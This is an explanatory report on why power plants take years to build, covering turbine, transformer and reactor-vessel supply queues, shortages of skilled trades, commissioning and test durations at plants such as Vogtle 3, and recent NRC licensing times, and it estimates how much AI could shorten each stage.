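The blades just behind the combustion chamber are among the hardest parts to make. They work in gas hotter than their alloy's melting point. An insulating ceramic coating and air flowing through internal channels keep them from melting. To make a blade, foundry workers mould wax around a ceramic core shaped like the air channels. They dip the wax in ceramic slurry repeatedly, letting each layer dry, until it has a hard shell. Then they melt out the wax and pour in a nickel alloy under vacuum.

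The furnace slowly lowers the filled mould out of its hot zone, so that the metal solidifies in one direction or, in the most demanding blades, as a single crystal. Lowering it faster would create flaws. Workers then dissolve the core, drill cooling holes, apply the coatings and inspect the blade with X-rays. A flaw at any of these stages can mean the blade has to be scrapped.

The physical minimum time to make a blade is weeks or months, but the queue is years long. How many blades the industry can make in a year depends on how many furnaces, coating chambers and trained people it has. Foundries such as Howmet and Precision Castparts in the United States also supply jet-engine makers, so turbine companies compete with them for the same furnaces.

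Large forgings are a similar constraint. Presses shape the heavy discs or shafts of a turbine's rotor, each from a single ingot, and few presses in the world can handle the largest pieces. Machining them takes large lathes and experienced operators. GE Vernova had added hundreds of manufacturing employees and machines by October 2025, according to Utility Dive.

Test stands mostly limit new designs rather than production, because manufacturers don't run every production turbine at full load before shipping it. Mitsubishi runs new models in its own power plant at Takasago for about 8,000 hours, or eleven months of continuous operation, before it regards them as proven. More computing can't shorten this test, because its purpose is to find out what happens to the metal after that many hours.

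Manufacturers also remember earlier busts. US developers added more than 50 GW of gas plants in 2002, and orders then collapsed. After a later, smaller upturn ended, GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in late 2017, and Siemens announced about 6,900, mostly in power and related divisions. Turbomachinery Magazine notes that the industry spent much of the past decade managing overcapacity.

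That history makes companies cautious about expansion. Mitsubishi's chief financial officer told investors that doubling capacity did not mean the company would immediately seek twice as many orders, according to Jaffe. Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* reported that Siemens Energy wants to keep data centres to about a quarter of its gas turbine business. An analyst quoted by Jaffe thinks GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW will depend on whether it can firm up future orders.

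### Whether stronger demand would shorten the queue

Many economists would say that the queue reflects investment decisions rather than a physical limit on turbine output. If demand were strong enough and sure to last, manufacturers would build more furnaces and train more machinists until the queue shrank. An economy run by advanced AI might create such demand.

Manufacturers have raised their production plans as demand has grown. In October 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification for going beyond 20 GW a year, according to Utility Dive. By December, the company planned to reach 24 GW by 2028, with the new capacity split between factories in France and South Carolina, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. In July 2026, it raised the target to 30 GW by 2030. In September, Strazik told investors that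 the company was speeding up its capacity additions by 50% that year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*.

Much of this expansion requires no new buildings. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its gas turbine factories by mid-2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans another 15. Mitsubishi aims to double its 2024 capacity.

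Smaller suppliers are also responding. Power Magazine reported that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market. According to a ServerNews headline, South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US turbine orders.

The manufacturers could also afford to invest more than they do, in furnaces for example, because they are returning billions to shareholders. GE Vernova doubled its share buyback authorisation to $20 billion in October 2026 and expected $16 billion to $17 billion of free cash flow for the year (Phillips, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, 2026). Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion of additional buybacks in November (Windkraft-Journal, *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*, 2026). A year earlier, it had put its major investment decisions at up to €2 billion.

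The argument is weakest on how long the response takes. GE Vernova plans to raise output by 50% in four years, or about 11% a year. Its contracted capacity more than doubled in one year, from 55 GW in mid-2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 116 GW. ServerNews reports that the company expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, but most of the extra turbines that those higher prices pay for will leave the factory between 2028 and 2030.

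Even a sharp fall in orders would not clear the queue soon. Suppose that from mid-2026 GE Vernova signed only 20 GW a year, less than a third of its pace in the first nine months of 2026. By the end of 2030 it would have signed another 90 GW and delivered 111 GW. The backlog would be 95 GW, and at an output of 30 GW a year, a new customer would still wait more than three years.

Some of the backlog may never become firm orders, since more than half of it is reservations. But the backlog also leaves out some demand. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that data centres had taken so much capacity that many other turbine users had postponed their decisions. Some of those buyers would presumably return if waiting times fell.

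A single buyer can still get a turbine quickly by paying more. Siemens Energy reports that customers pay extra for early delivery because speed currently matters more to them than efficiency. An AI company with enough money could avoid the queue by using small turbines or fuel cells. It could also buy another customer's place in the queue, but that would not increase the supply of large turbines.

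The investment argument therefore holds over five to ten years, but not for a plant that a developer wants to start now. Additional demand lengthens the queue at first and shortens it only after factories expand. That expansion takes two to four years even inside existing buildings, a delay that growth models without queues leave out.

### Transformers and reactor vessels

Every large power plant also needs a step-up transformer, which raises the generator's voltage to that of the transmission line. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average US lead time in the second quarter of 2025 at 144 weeks for these units and 128 weeks for other large power transformers. Workers wind much of the copper by hand, dry the insulation in vacuum ovens and test each unit at high voltage. The core needs a magnetic steel that only Cleveland-Cliffs makes in the United States.

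A wait of 144 weeks is about 33 months. In the example of the gas plant with a 48-month turbine wait, the transformer could arrive 15 months late without delaying the project. Solar and battery projects don't have this slack, because the rest of their equipment and construction can take two years or less. A developer who waited for permits before ordering the transformer would finish everything else and then have to wait for it. The more AI speeds up permitting, the more likely it is that the opening date will depend on the transformer.

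GE Vernova's electrification business, which includes transformers and other grid equipment, had an equipment backlog of $42.2 billion at the end of September 2026, up 60% in a year. Its quarterly revenue was $3.9 billion, according to Phillips. At that rate the backlog would take about 2.7 years to clear, in line with Wood Mackenzie's lead times. Revenue grew by 51%, but part of that came from buying the transformer maker Prolec GE, which by itself didn't increase the global supply of transformers.

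Expanding transformer production takes about as long as expanding turbine production. Prolec has invested about $300 million in plants in the United States and Mexico, and spending is due to peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028, according to StatementDog's summary of the earnings call, *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. According to the same summary, managers see no obvious capacity bottleneck at Prolec, so shortages may differ between transformer types. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

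Fewer companies can supply a large reactor's pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel. Its largest forged rings and heads require a press with a force of about 14,000 tonnes. Japan Steel Works, Doosan in South Korea and several Chinese companies have such presses. No US forge can make the largest pieces for an AP1000, and Doosan built the vessels for Vogtle.

Planners commonly allow three to four years for delivery of a reactor vessel. Chinese crews now install it about 18 months after first concrete, based on the second AP1000 series. To match that pace, a developer has to order the vessel 18 to 30 months before pouring any concrete. Licensing now takes years, which leaves ample time to order that early. If AI cut licensing and preparation to a few months, the site would be ready when the forge had barely started the vessel.

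Forge owners don't publish how many vessels they have on order, so their queue can't be calculated as it was for turbines. Their last boom ended as the turbine boom had. Around 2008, when utilities expected a nuclear revival, Japan Steel Works could make the main forgings for only about four large reactors a year and set out to roughly triple that. The Fukushima accident in 2011 then removed much of the demand.

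### Electricians, welders and pipefitters

Once the equipment arrives, people have to install it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* projects numbers for each trade from 2024 to 2034.

| Trade | Jobs in 2024 | Growth by 2034 | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 819,000 | 9% | 81,000 |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 505,000 | 4% | 44,000 |
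| Welders, cutters and solderers | 457,000 | 2% | 46,000 |

Job growth accounts for about a tenth of the openings for electricians. The rest come from people who retire or move to other work, so the industry has to recruit heavily just to stay the same size. Retirement accounts for less of this turnover than the industry warns. The median electrician or welder is about 40, slightly younger than the median American worker.

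Training takes longer than most construction projects allow. Electricians and pipefitters usually serve an apprenticeship of four or five years, combining classes with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year. A beginner can learn basic welding in months, but welding high-pressure steam pipe requires much more practice and a qualification test for the type of joint. An electrical apprentice who starts in January 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032, about when GE Vernova will deliver a turbine ordered now. Until then, apprentices do useful work under supervision.

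Contractors report that worker shortages already delay their projects. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 92% of firms that were hiring had trouble filling positions, and 45% had projects running late because they or their subcontractors were short of workers. Another trade group, Associated Builders and Contractors, estimated that construction needed 349,000 workers in 2026 beyond normal hiring. Both groups lobby for training money and easier immigration, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Their figures also cover all construction, so they are weak evidence of shortages in the particular skills a power plant needs.

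Data centre builders compete for the same workers, and they need electricians above all. They can often pay more than a utility, and they tend to want new power plants in the regions where they are already hiring. Google announced in 2025 that it would fund the electrical industry's main training body, with the aim of training 100,000 existing workers and 30,000 new apprentices by 2030. Even if all the apprentices finished, they would fill less than five months of the openings that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects.

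Pay and working conditions partly explain the shortage. A project that offers higher wages and covers travel can attract electricians from other states. If several large projects did this at once, they would mostly take workers from one another until higher wages drew more people into training and those people qualified.

### What AI could change

AI-directed engineering could bring one plant forward considerably by letting its developer order equipment earlier. When GE Vernova's delivery dates were slipping by more than two months for every month that passed, the 5.4 months that faster design saved in the worked example would have brought delivery forward by about a year. Plants further back in the queue would then wait longer. If all developers used the same software, they would all order earlier and keep the same places in the queue.

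Buyers as a group would benefit from better use of existing manufacturing slots. Developers have reserved 63 GW of turbines from GE Vernova, and some of their projects will fail to get permits, finance or gas. Gas Processing News' *GE Vernova expects 80 GW of gas turbine contracts by year's end* (2025) lists state and local permits and pipelines among the biggest obstacles to new gas plants. An AI system that tracked every project's permit filings and loan agreements could identify early the reservations for projects likely to fail. If a fifth of the reserved capacity were freed, the queue would shrink by 12.6 GW, or about five months of output at the 2030 rate. Manufacturers would still have to agree to reassign the slots, and some reservation holders would fight to keep them.

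Small percentage gains in factory output add up because they apply to every turbine ahead in the queue. If AI raised GE Vernova's output 20% above plan from the start of 2027, through better scheduling, fewer breakdowns and less scrap, the June 2026 backlog would clear around the end of July 2030, seven months earlier than in the table. That would save a new customer more time than the gas plant in the example would save if its paperwork were done ten times faster, and it would help everyone in the queue.

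Reducing scrap is a promising use of AI because foundries collect detailed data on each casting. If one blade in five failed inspection and AI halved that rate, the same furnaces would yield 12.5% more good blades. These numbers are illustrative because foundries keep their real scrap rates confidential. More blades would raise turbine output only if forgings, machining and assembly could keep up. GE Vernova is investing in AI to automate its business processes, and ServerNews reports that the company expects this to improve its profitability, but that would not necessarily mean more turbines.

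AI could also help manufacturers approve new suppliers. Before a turbine company buys blades from an unfamiliar foundry, its engineers audit the site, order trial castings, cut some open and test others to destruction. Software can search worldwide for foundries with idle furnaces, prepare the audit and interpret scans of the castings. But the foundry still has to pour the trial parts, and the laboratory has to hold samples under load at high temperature until they deform.

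Redesigning a blade to make it easier to cast could raise output further. AI can compare thousands of cooling-channel shapes and predict which would fail least often in the mould. The benefit would take time, because a redesigned blade needs new tooling and a long trial in a running engine. If a manufacturer required the full 8,000 hours, approval would still take about eleven months after the design was finished, even if the design took a day instead of a year. A minor change could need a much shorter trial.

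For site workers, AI can provide simulators, instant feedback on practice welds and step-by-step guidance on the job. This might shorten the classroom part of an apprenticeship, but state licensing rules usually require a minimum number of hours worked. Directing qualified workers better would help sooner. At the older US reactor sites, raising the productive share of crews' hours from 25% to 30% would have had the same effect as hiring a fifth more workers, and a contractor could make this kind of improvement on a project already under way. Construction robots could add labour later.

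None of this opens a production slot in a full factory. That requires more furnaces, presses and test equipment, each with its own supplier and lead time. New factories are themselves construction projects that need permits, transformers and electricians. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

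## Test procedures and start-up logs: steps with a minimum duration

Commissioning follows turbine installation and is on the critical path in every version of the worked example. Physical processes account for part of the six months the example allowed for it. The rest is due to rules and contracts that fix the length of a test, waits for specialists, and repairs. Construction also has physical minimum times, starting with the concrete.

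### Concrete, welds and pipes

Concrete hardens because cement reacts with water. Engineers usually specify its strength at 28 days. It typically reaches about two-thirds of that in a week, and crews can often start on the next section of wall after one to several days. The reaction runs faster when the concrete is warm, and engineers estimate its progress with the maturity formula:

M = Σ (T − T₀) × Δt

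T is the temperature of the concrete during each interval Δt, and T₀ is the temperature at which hardening practically stops, often taken as −10 °C. Seven days at 20 °C give 210 degree-days. At 40 °C, the concrete would reach the same total in 4.2 days. But hardening also gives off heat, and in a turbine foundation several metres thick, the core can become so much hotter than the surface that the block cracks. Contractors therefore let thick pours cool slowly, sometimes for weeks.

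Fast-setting cement and precast sections shorten the wait for concrete to cure. At Vogtle, contractors combined several pours into one, partly to reduce curing time, ENR reported. AI adds less than these methods do. Sensors in the concrete can show that it is strong enough on day four, so a crew needn't wait until a fixed day seven, and a good schedule gives the crew other work in the meantime.

Welding leaves thick chromium-steel steam pipes hard, brittle and under stress near the joint. To correct this, technicians wrap the joint in electric heaters, bring it slowly to roughly 750 °C, hold it there for an hour or more depending on its thickness, and let it cool slowly. Faster heating would create new stresses, because the outside would expand before the inside. The cycle takes about a day, but a contractor with enough heaters and technicians can treat many joints at once.

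To test the pipes for leaks, crews fill them with water and raise the pressure to between 1.25 and 1.5 times the design pressure. They may hold the full pressure for only ten minutes, but filling, inspecting and draining can take days. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* requires operators to raise the pressure in stages and look for leaks at each one. If a weld, pipe wall or vessel wall leaks, they must repair it and repeat the test.

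Crews flush pipes until the filters stay clean, not for a fixed time. Pumps drive water or oil through the pipes fast enough to carry away grit and welding debris. Pipe sections cleaned and sealed at the factory need less flushing.

### Commissioning a combined-cycle plant

Engineers first check individual wires, valves and motors, then whole systems such as cooling water. The next step is first firing, which the Australian power company Snowy Hydro (2025) describes as the gas turbine igniting and reaching full speed for the first time. Operators can then synchronise the generator with the grid soon afterwards, by matching its frequency and voltage to the grid's and closing a breaker. At the Tennessee Valley Authority's Paradise plant in Kentucky, they fired the turbine on a Monday and planned to synchronise it the next day, according to Daily Energy Insider.

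The steam side takes longer. Once Paradise's gas turbines had reached full load, the operators planned another three weeks of steam blows, in which they send steam through the boiler and pipes and out into the air. The steam carries off rust and weld fragments that would otherwise hit the steam turbine's blades. Engineers compare its scouring force with that of normal operation:

R = (m_b² × v_b) / (m_n² × v_n)

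Here m is the mass of steam flowing per second, v is its volume per kilogram, and b and n stand for the blow and normal full load. If R is above 1, the blow pulls harder on loose particles than steam will in service. Steam at a quarter of the normal pressure has about four times the volume, so half the normal flow gives an R of 1. Crews hold a polished metal plate in the exhaust and stop blowing once few enough particles mark it. Then they remove the temporary pipes and reconnect the turbine. Dirtier pipes need more blows, and skipping chemical cleaning before the blows can damage equipment or delay the project later.

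During tuning, technicians adjust how the fuel divides among the burners at each load to keep the flame from pulsating or producing too much nitrogen oxide. Few people can do this for a given turbine model, and a project may have to wait for one of them. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on the development and commissioning of new combined cycle gas turbine* (2019) warns that experience of commissioning new plants of this type is becoming scarcer.

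According to Power Magazine's *How to conduct a plant performance test*, a separate team brings its own precision instruments for the performance test and measures output and fuel use during steady running. Contracts often add a reliability run, in which the plant must operate for between three days and a month without a serious fault. Regulators may also have conditions. *Combined Cycle Unit In-Service Test Criteria*, a document filed with Missouri's utility regulator, requires a unit to start up to its nominal capacity and shut down on the operator's command, and to pass every test its equipment contracts guarantee.

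The table gives estimates of how long each step would delay a plant with no serious defects. The durations reflect common practice and vary between projects.

| Step | Likely minimum | What sets the length | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation curing | 1–4 weeks | Physics | Other cement, precast sections |
| Weld treatment, pressure tests | 1 week | Physics, code rules | Fewer welds on site |
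| Flushing and cleaning | 1–2 weeks | Physics, dirt | Clean, sealed factory pipework |
| First firing, synchronising | A few days | Checks, defects | Fewer defects |
| Steam blows, refitting | 3–5 weeks | Physics, dirt | Clean, sealed factory pipework |
| Tuning | 1–2 weeks | Specialists | Automatic or remote tuning |
| Performance and reliability runs | 1–5 weeks | Contract, specialists | A different contract |

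These add up to between two and four and a half months. The steps from flushing onwards take one and a half to three and a half months, compared with the six months of commissioning in the worked example.

### Starting up a reactor

A reactor needs more tests because operators must prove its safety systems before they can use it. Crews first fill the containment with compressed air to test its strength and measure how much leaks out. At Vogtle 3 they ran the two tests in succession, and Georgia Power announced the result in July 2020 (*Latest Round of Major Tests Completed on Vogtle Unit 3 Containment Vessel*). In October they finished the cold hydrostatic test, which confirmed that the coolant system's welds, joints and pipes did not leak under pressure, according to ANS's *Major milestone reached at Vogtle-3*.

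In the hot functional tests, operators bring the plant to its working temperature and pressure without fuel, using heat from the coolant pumps. Westinghouse requires at least 240 hours at full flow, half of them at 268 °C or hotter. A part that vibrates ten times a second goes through 8.6 million cycles in that time, enough to reveal some kinds of wear. The required 240 hours are ten days, but the whole series of tests took 42 days at Vogtle 4 and about 95 at Vogtle 3.

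Operators then load the fuel one assembly at a time and check the neutron detectors after each. An AP1000 has 157 assemblies, and loading them took four days at Vogtle 3 and two at Vogtle 4. To reach first criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, operators withdraw control rods and dilute the neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant. Westinghouse limits the rise in reactor power to less than tenfold per minute. At that limit, a hundred-millionfold increase would take little more than eight minutes. The dilution and checks take longer, but still only hours or days.

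After low-power tests, operators raise the output in steps. Engineers have to evaluate and approve the results at each hold point before operators go higher. Vogtle 3 stopped at 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% of full power. NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 3* (2023), an inspection report, describes simulated losses of outside power at two of these levels and a deliberate shutdown from 100%. In another test, operators shut the reactor down from a remote workstation and had to keep it stable for at least 30 minutes. The tests are short, but operators have to restart the reactor after each shutdown.

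### Testing and repairs at Vogtle 3

Vogtle 3 took 827 days to go from the start of hot tests to commercial operation. The table compares each stage with the fastest of three other recent units. San'ao 2 and Changjiang 3 are Hualong Ones, Chinese pressurised-water reactors of about the same size as Vogtle 3.

| Vogtle 3 milestone | Date | Days since previous | Fastest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
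| Hot tests begin | 25 April 2021 | – | – |
| Hot tests reported complete | 29 July 2021 | 95 | 42 (Vogtle 4) |
| Fuel loading begins | 13 October 2022 | 441 | 108 (Vogtle 4) |
| Fuel loading ends | 17 October 2022 | 4 | 2 (Vogtle 4) |
| First criticality | 6 March 2023 | 140 | 30 (San'ao 2) |
| Connection to the grid | 1 April 2023 | 26 | 22 (Changjiang 3) |
| Full power | 29 May 2023 | 58 | – |
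| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 63 | 47 or less from grid connection (Changjiang 3) |

Georgia Power expected Vogtle Unit 3's hot functional tests to take six to eight weeks (*Vogtle Unit 3 begins Hot Functional Testing*), but the unit needed two months just to reach its operating temperature and pressure (Georgia Power, *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches normal operating pressure and temperature*, 2021). When the tests ended, Southern Company's chief executive expected fuel loading around the turn of the year (Power Magazine, *Fuel Loading Only Major Milestone Left for Vogtle Unit 3 Nuclear Project*), but loading started more than nine months later than that. Crews spent much of the time on the repairs and missing inspection records described earlier, according to Georgia Power (2022).

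More faults appeared after fuel loading. Georgia Power's *Twenty-eighth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023) mentions trouble with the control rod tests and vibration in the pipes of a system that releases pressure in an emergency. Repairing the vibration moved the planned opening to April, and each month after March cost Southern $15 million, according to T&D World's *Testing Issues Push Back Vogtle Timeline*. A month later, T&D World's *Southern Execs Again Push Back Vogtle Timeline* reported a valve that leaked two drips a minute, an unexplained problem with the flow through some coolant pumps, and a new target of May or June. In June, engineers found a degraded hydrogen seal in the main generator, which delayed the unit again, according to S&P Global.

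The fastest comparisons add up to 251 days. That total still includes 108 days in which Vogtle 4 was mostly finishing other work and paperwork before loading fuel, and excluding them leaves 143 days. Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023) gives the dates for Vogtle 4's hot tests and fuel loading. The Chinese dates come from World Nuclear News' *Initial fuel loading completed at second San'ao unit* (2026), *Second San'ao unit achieves first criticality* (2026) and *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026).

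By this measure, testing took five to eight months of Vogtle 3's 27-month start-up. Repairs, missing records, unfinished work and inexperience accounted for the other 19 to 22 months. This split is approximate because no single plant has matched all the fastest times, the Chinese reactors have a different design, and their times may include some repairs.

The NRC decided quickly once the records were complete. At Unit 4, it cleared the reactor for fuel loading a week after Southern Nuclear's final submission.

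Plants also generate some electricity before they officially enter service. Vogtle 3 had generated more than 800,000 megawatt-hours by then, equal to about 30 days at full output.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar farms and batteries have no steam pipes to clean and few moving parts. Technicians take minutes to check the polarity, voltage and insulation of each string of panels. They start the inverters one block at a time, so a faulty inverter delays only its own block. Factories have already tested the battery modules, so the site team mainly checks connections, cooling, fire protection and controls.

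The parts shared by the whole plant take longer. After filling the main transformer with oil, crews typically let it stand for a day or more to let gas bubbles escape. A four-hour battery needs about nine hours for a full charge and discharge, and a solar capacity test needs several days of suitable sunshine. The grid operator also checks how the plant responds to changes in voltage and frequency. If there are no defects, the steps that hold up the whole plant might take one to three weeks. Commissioning often takes longer because technicians are scarce, control systems fail to communicate or the grid operator has no earlier test date.

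### What AI could shorten

AI could save the most time by preventing defects, which delayed Vogtle 3 far more than the tests did. But it would have to catch them during construction, because once the plant is hot, even a small repair can require operators to cool it down, replace the part and heat it up again. A system that compared photographs and measurements of each pipe support with the drawings might find a vibration risk before anyone loaded fuel.

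Test planning offers a smaller gain. Vogtle Unit 4 completed its hot tests 53 days faster than Unit 3, in less than half the time. Georgia Power credits lessons from Unit 3, including better procedures and the use of an auxiliary boiler. An AI system with records from earlier plants could give a first unit some of this experience. AI could also look for duplicate requirements. Before Unit 4's start-up, the licensing team got the NRC's approval to merge inspections that relied on the same test or analysis, which reduced the total by 29.

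Fault diagnosis and sensor analysis would help during the tests themselves. When the flow through Vogtle 3's coolant pumps looked wrong, engineers had to work out whether the pumps had a physical defect. Software could compare the flow with motor current, temperature and vibration within minutes, and suggest which measurement to take next. It could also prepare the results at each hold point, though engineers would still have to approve them. If a pump were faulty, the project would still have to wait for a repair or a spare.

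Unit 4 shows that knowing about a fault in advance can help very little. In August 2023, Georgia Power said it was resolving Unit 3's start-up problems in advance at Unit 4. Months later, a vibration similar to Unit 3's still delayed Unit 4, after a faulty coolant pump motor had already pushed its opening into 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Unit 4 reached criticality on 14 February 2024 (Georgia Power, 2024), 179 days after fuel loading, compared with 140 days for Unit 3.

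Shortening the tests themselves would mostly require changing the rules. Because the design is standard, Westinghouse's test programme already exempts later AP1000s from some tests, including one that measures how coolant circulates without pumps. A digital twin, a detailed computer model of the plant, might justify more exemptions once measurements from the first unit had confirmed its accuracy. But a standard design does not guarantee that crews have built each unit correctly, and individual plants can have their own faults, such as the leaking valve and worn seal at Vogtle 3.

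### Share of the full schedule

The 143 to 251 days of start-up for a large reactor don't include the time concrete takes to harden. If 20 sections of the building had to go up one after another, and each needed three to seven days to harden, curing would add two to five months, for a total of 7 to 13 months. The figure of 20 sections is an assumption.

| Plant | Full schedule | Minimum-duration steps | Share |
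|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas, 48-month turbine lead time | 70 months | 2–4.5 months | 3–6% |
| Reactor like Vogtle 3, from first concrete | 124 months | 7–13 months | 6–10% |
| Reactor at China's target pace, from first concrete | 56 months | 7–13 months | 13–23% |
| Solar farm with batteries | 24 months | 1–3 weeks | 1–3% |

The true shares could plausibly be half or twice as large, because some curing and testing overlaps with other work and public records rarely separate testing time from waiting time. Early evidence from China's second AP1000 series suggests that most of the time still goes into construction. Construction of Haiyang 3 started in July 2022, and the unit completed its hot tests about 49 months later, in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot tests completed at third Haiyang unit* (2026). The owner aimed to load fuel and connect the unit to the grid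 by the end of 2026.

These steps matter more as AI shortens the rest of the project. In the worked example, a gas plant with a 12-month turbine lead time, fast paperwork and instant construction was ready at month 18.6, and commissioning took almost a third of that time. If nothing needed repair and no specialist arrived late, commissioning would take 1.5 to 3.5 months, and the plant would be ready between months 14 and 16.

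## Tests of AI on permits, reactor licences and grid studies

Work on permits and grid connections consists almost entirely of paperwork and computer modelling, so AI could in principle speed up more of this stage than of any other. Laboratories, developers and agencies have begun to test this, but most of their trials measured how fast a tool produced a document or a calculation, and few followed a project through to its permit.

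### How an NRC review works

Reactor developers usually talk to NRC staff for years before they apply. X-energy, which designs small gas-cooled reactors, started these talks in 2018, according to Utility Dive. The application for its first commercial plant followed in 2025. The plant, called Long Mott, would have four reactors and supply heat and 320 megawatts of electricity to a Dow chemical site in Texas.

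According to the NRC's project page, Dow's subsidiary applied on 31 March 2025. The staff took six weeks to check that the application was complete enough to review, accepted it on 12 May and set a schedule in June. They planned to draft every section of their safety evaluation and list the gaps in the information by February 2026. A fuller version then went to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts. Other staff reviewed the environmental effects at the same time.

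When reviewers can't reach a conclusion from the application, they send a request for additional information, a formal question that the applicant must answer before the review can go on. Managers approve the question, the applicant's engineers prepare an answer, and both go on the official record. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that one round typically takes 60 to 90 days. An answer can lead to another question. The small-reactor company NuScale received more than 4,000 questions when it sought certification for its first design, and spent over $500 million and 2 million labour hours on the application. Its engineers were also still changing the design, and when they revised the valves of the emergency cooling system, the reviewers had to review that part again.

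Long Mott's permit covers only construction, and the company must apply separately for operating licences, as World Nuclear News' *Licensing milestone for Texas SMR plant* explains. The operating review can run while crews build, so it delays the plant only if it outlasts construction.

### Why recent reviews were faster

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for licensing decisions, according to the NRC. The limit for a new reactor is 18 months. Utility Dive reports that the agency's own figure for a typical construction permit is 36 months. Even before the order, reviews had begun to finish early. The table uses figures from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*.

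| Safety review | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 (test reactor) | 21 months | 18 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2 (test reactors) | 14 months | 10 months |
| Abilene Christian University (research reactor) | 22 months | 21 months |
| NuScale US460 (standard design) | 24 months | 22 months |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 (power reactor) | 27 months | 18 months |

Together the five reviews took 89 months instead of 108, a saving of 18%. TerraPower's review accounts for almost half of the saving. The company is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and applied for a construction permit in March 2024, after years of preparatory talks, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) reports that the permit came in March 2026. TerraPower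 therefore waited two years, but the 18 months in the table cover only the safety review.

Long Mott received its permit on 9 November 2026 (August, 2026, *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*). The NRC issued it three days before the end of the 18-month limit, counted from the day it accepted the application, and just over 19 months after Dow's subsidiary submitted it. It was the agency's third construction permit for an advanced reactor in 2026 (NRC, 2026). *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the agency has also approved a 300-megawatt reactor for the Tennessee Valley Authority. X-energy's permit has raised hopes of a nuclear comeback, but costs are still high (Young, 2026, *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*). Dow hasn't decided whether to build Long Mott, so the quick review hasn't yet made any electricity available sooner.

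AI can't explain much of this improvement, because the NRC was already beating its schedules before it had the tools. It launched its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). By then the staff had finished every review in the table except TerraPower's, which had about four months to go. In March 2026 the agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop that most of its uses of AI were still pilots. Three months later Sall said that AI was shortening reviews, by months according to the headline of *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). That may be true of reviews under way in 2026.

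The NRC planned to use AI for acceptance reviews and licensing during 2026. The acceptance review at Long Mott took six weeks, so fully automating it would have saved at most six weeks there.

New regulations explain little of the improvement either. The first major change to reactor rules under the executive order became final only in October 2026 (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*). It lets applicants use test data and analyses from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has demonstrated. In July the NRC had proposed two larger changes, a rewrite of its environmental rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal*) and a 553-page licensing overhaul (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects work on the rules to continue well into 2027 (Murphy,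 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

Better management and better applications are the more likely causes. The NRC told August that its staff finished the Long Mott safety review a month early by using a core team of experts and working closely with the applicant. X-energy credited its complete application and the long preparatory talks. For Hermes 2, the staff reused environmental information from Hermes 1. For Long Mott, they wrote an environmental assessment. The American Nuclear Society's *Dow gets EA/FONSI for Seadrift project* (2026) explains that this involves much less work than a full impact statement. Power Magazine reported that the staff finished the assessment in under 12 months. The NRC justified the shorter route by citing the project's relatively low potential for environmental harm.

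The agency has made similar gains on routine work at existing reactors. Dave and colleagues say it cut staff hours by 35% and schedules by 40% without AI. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) argues that the NRC has shortened reviews without making them less thorough, though the alliance campaigns for new reactors.

Extra staff didn't cause the improvement, because the NRC has been shrinking. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that a commissioner told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. The GAO (2026) lists having enough knowledgeable licensing staff among the matters that need the agency's prompt attention. If applications multiply while experts keep leaving, AI may be what allows the NRC to hold to 18 months. The delay it prevented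 would be hard to see in a table of review times.

### AI-drafted licensing documents

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) reported a trial of Gordian, an AI tool made by Everstar. The department has its own safety approval process for demonstration reactors, and a developer who then wants to sell the design commercially has to present much of the same material to the NRC in a different form. In one day, Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page section of an NRC application, which usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the result for accuracy, consistency and missing information.

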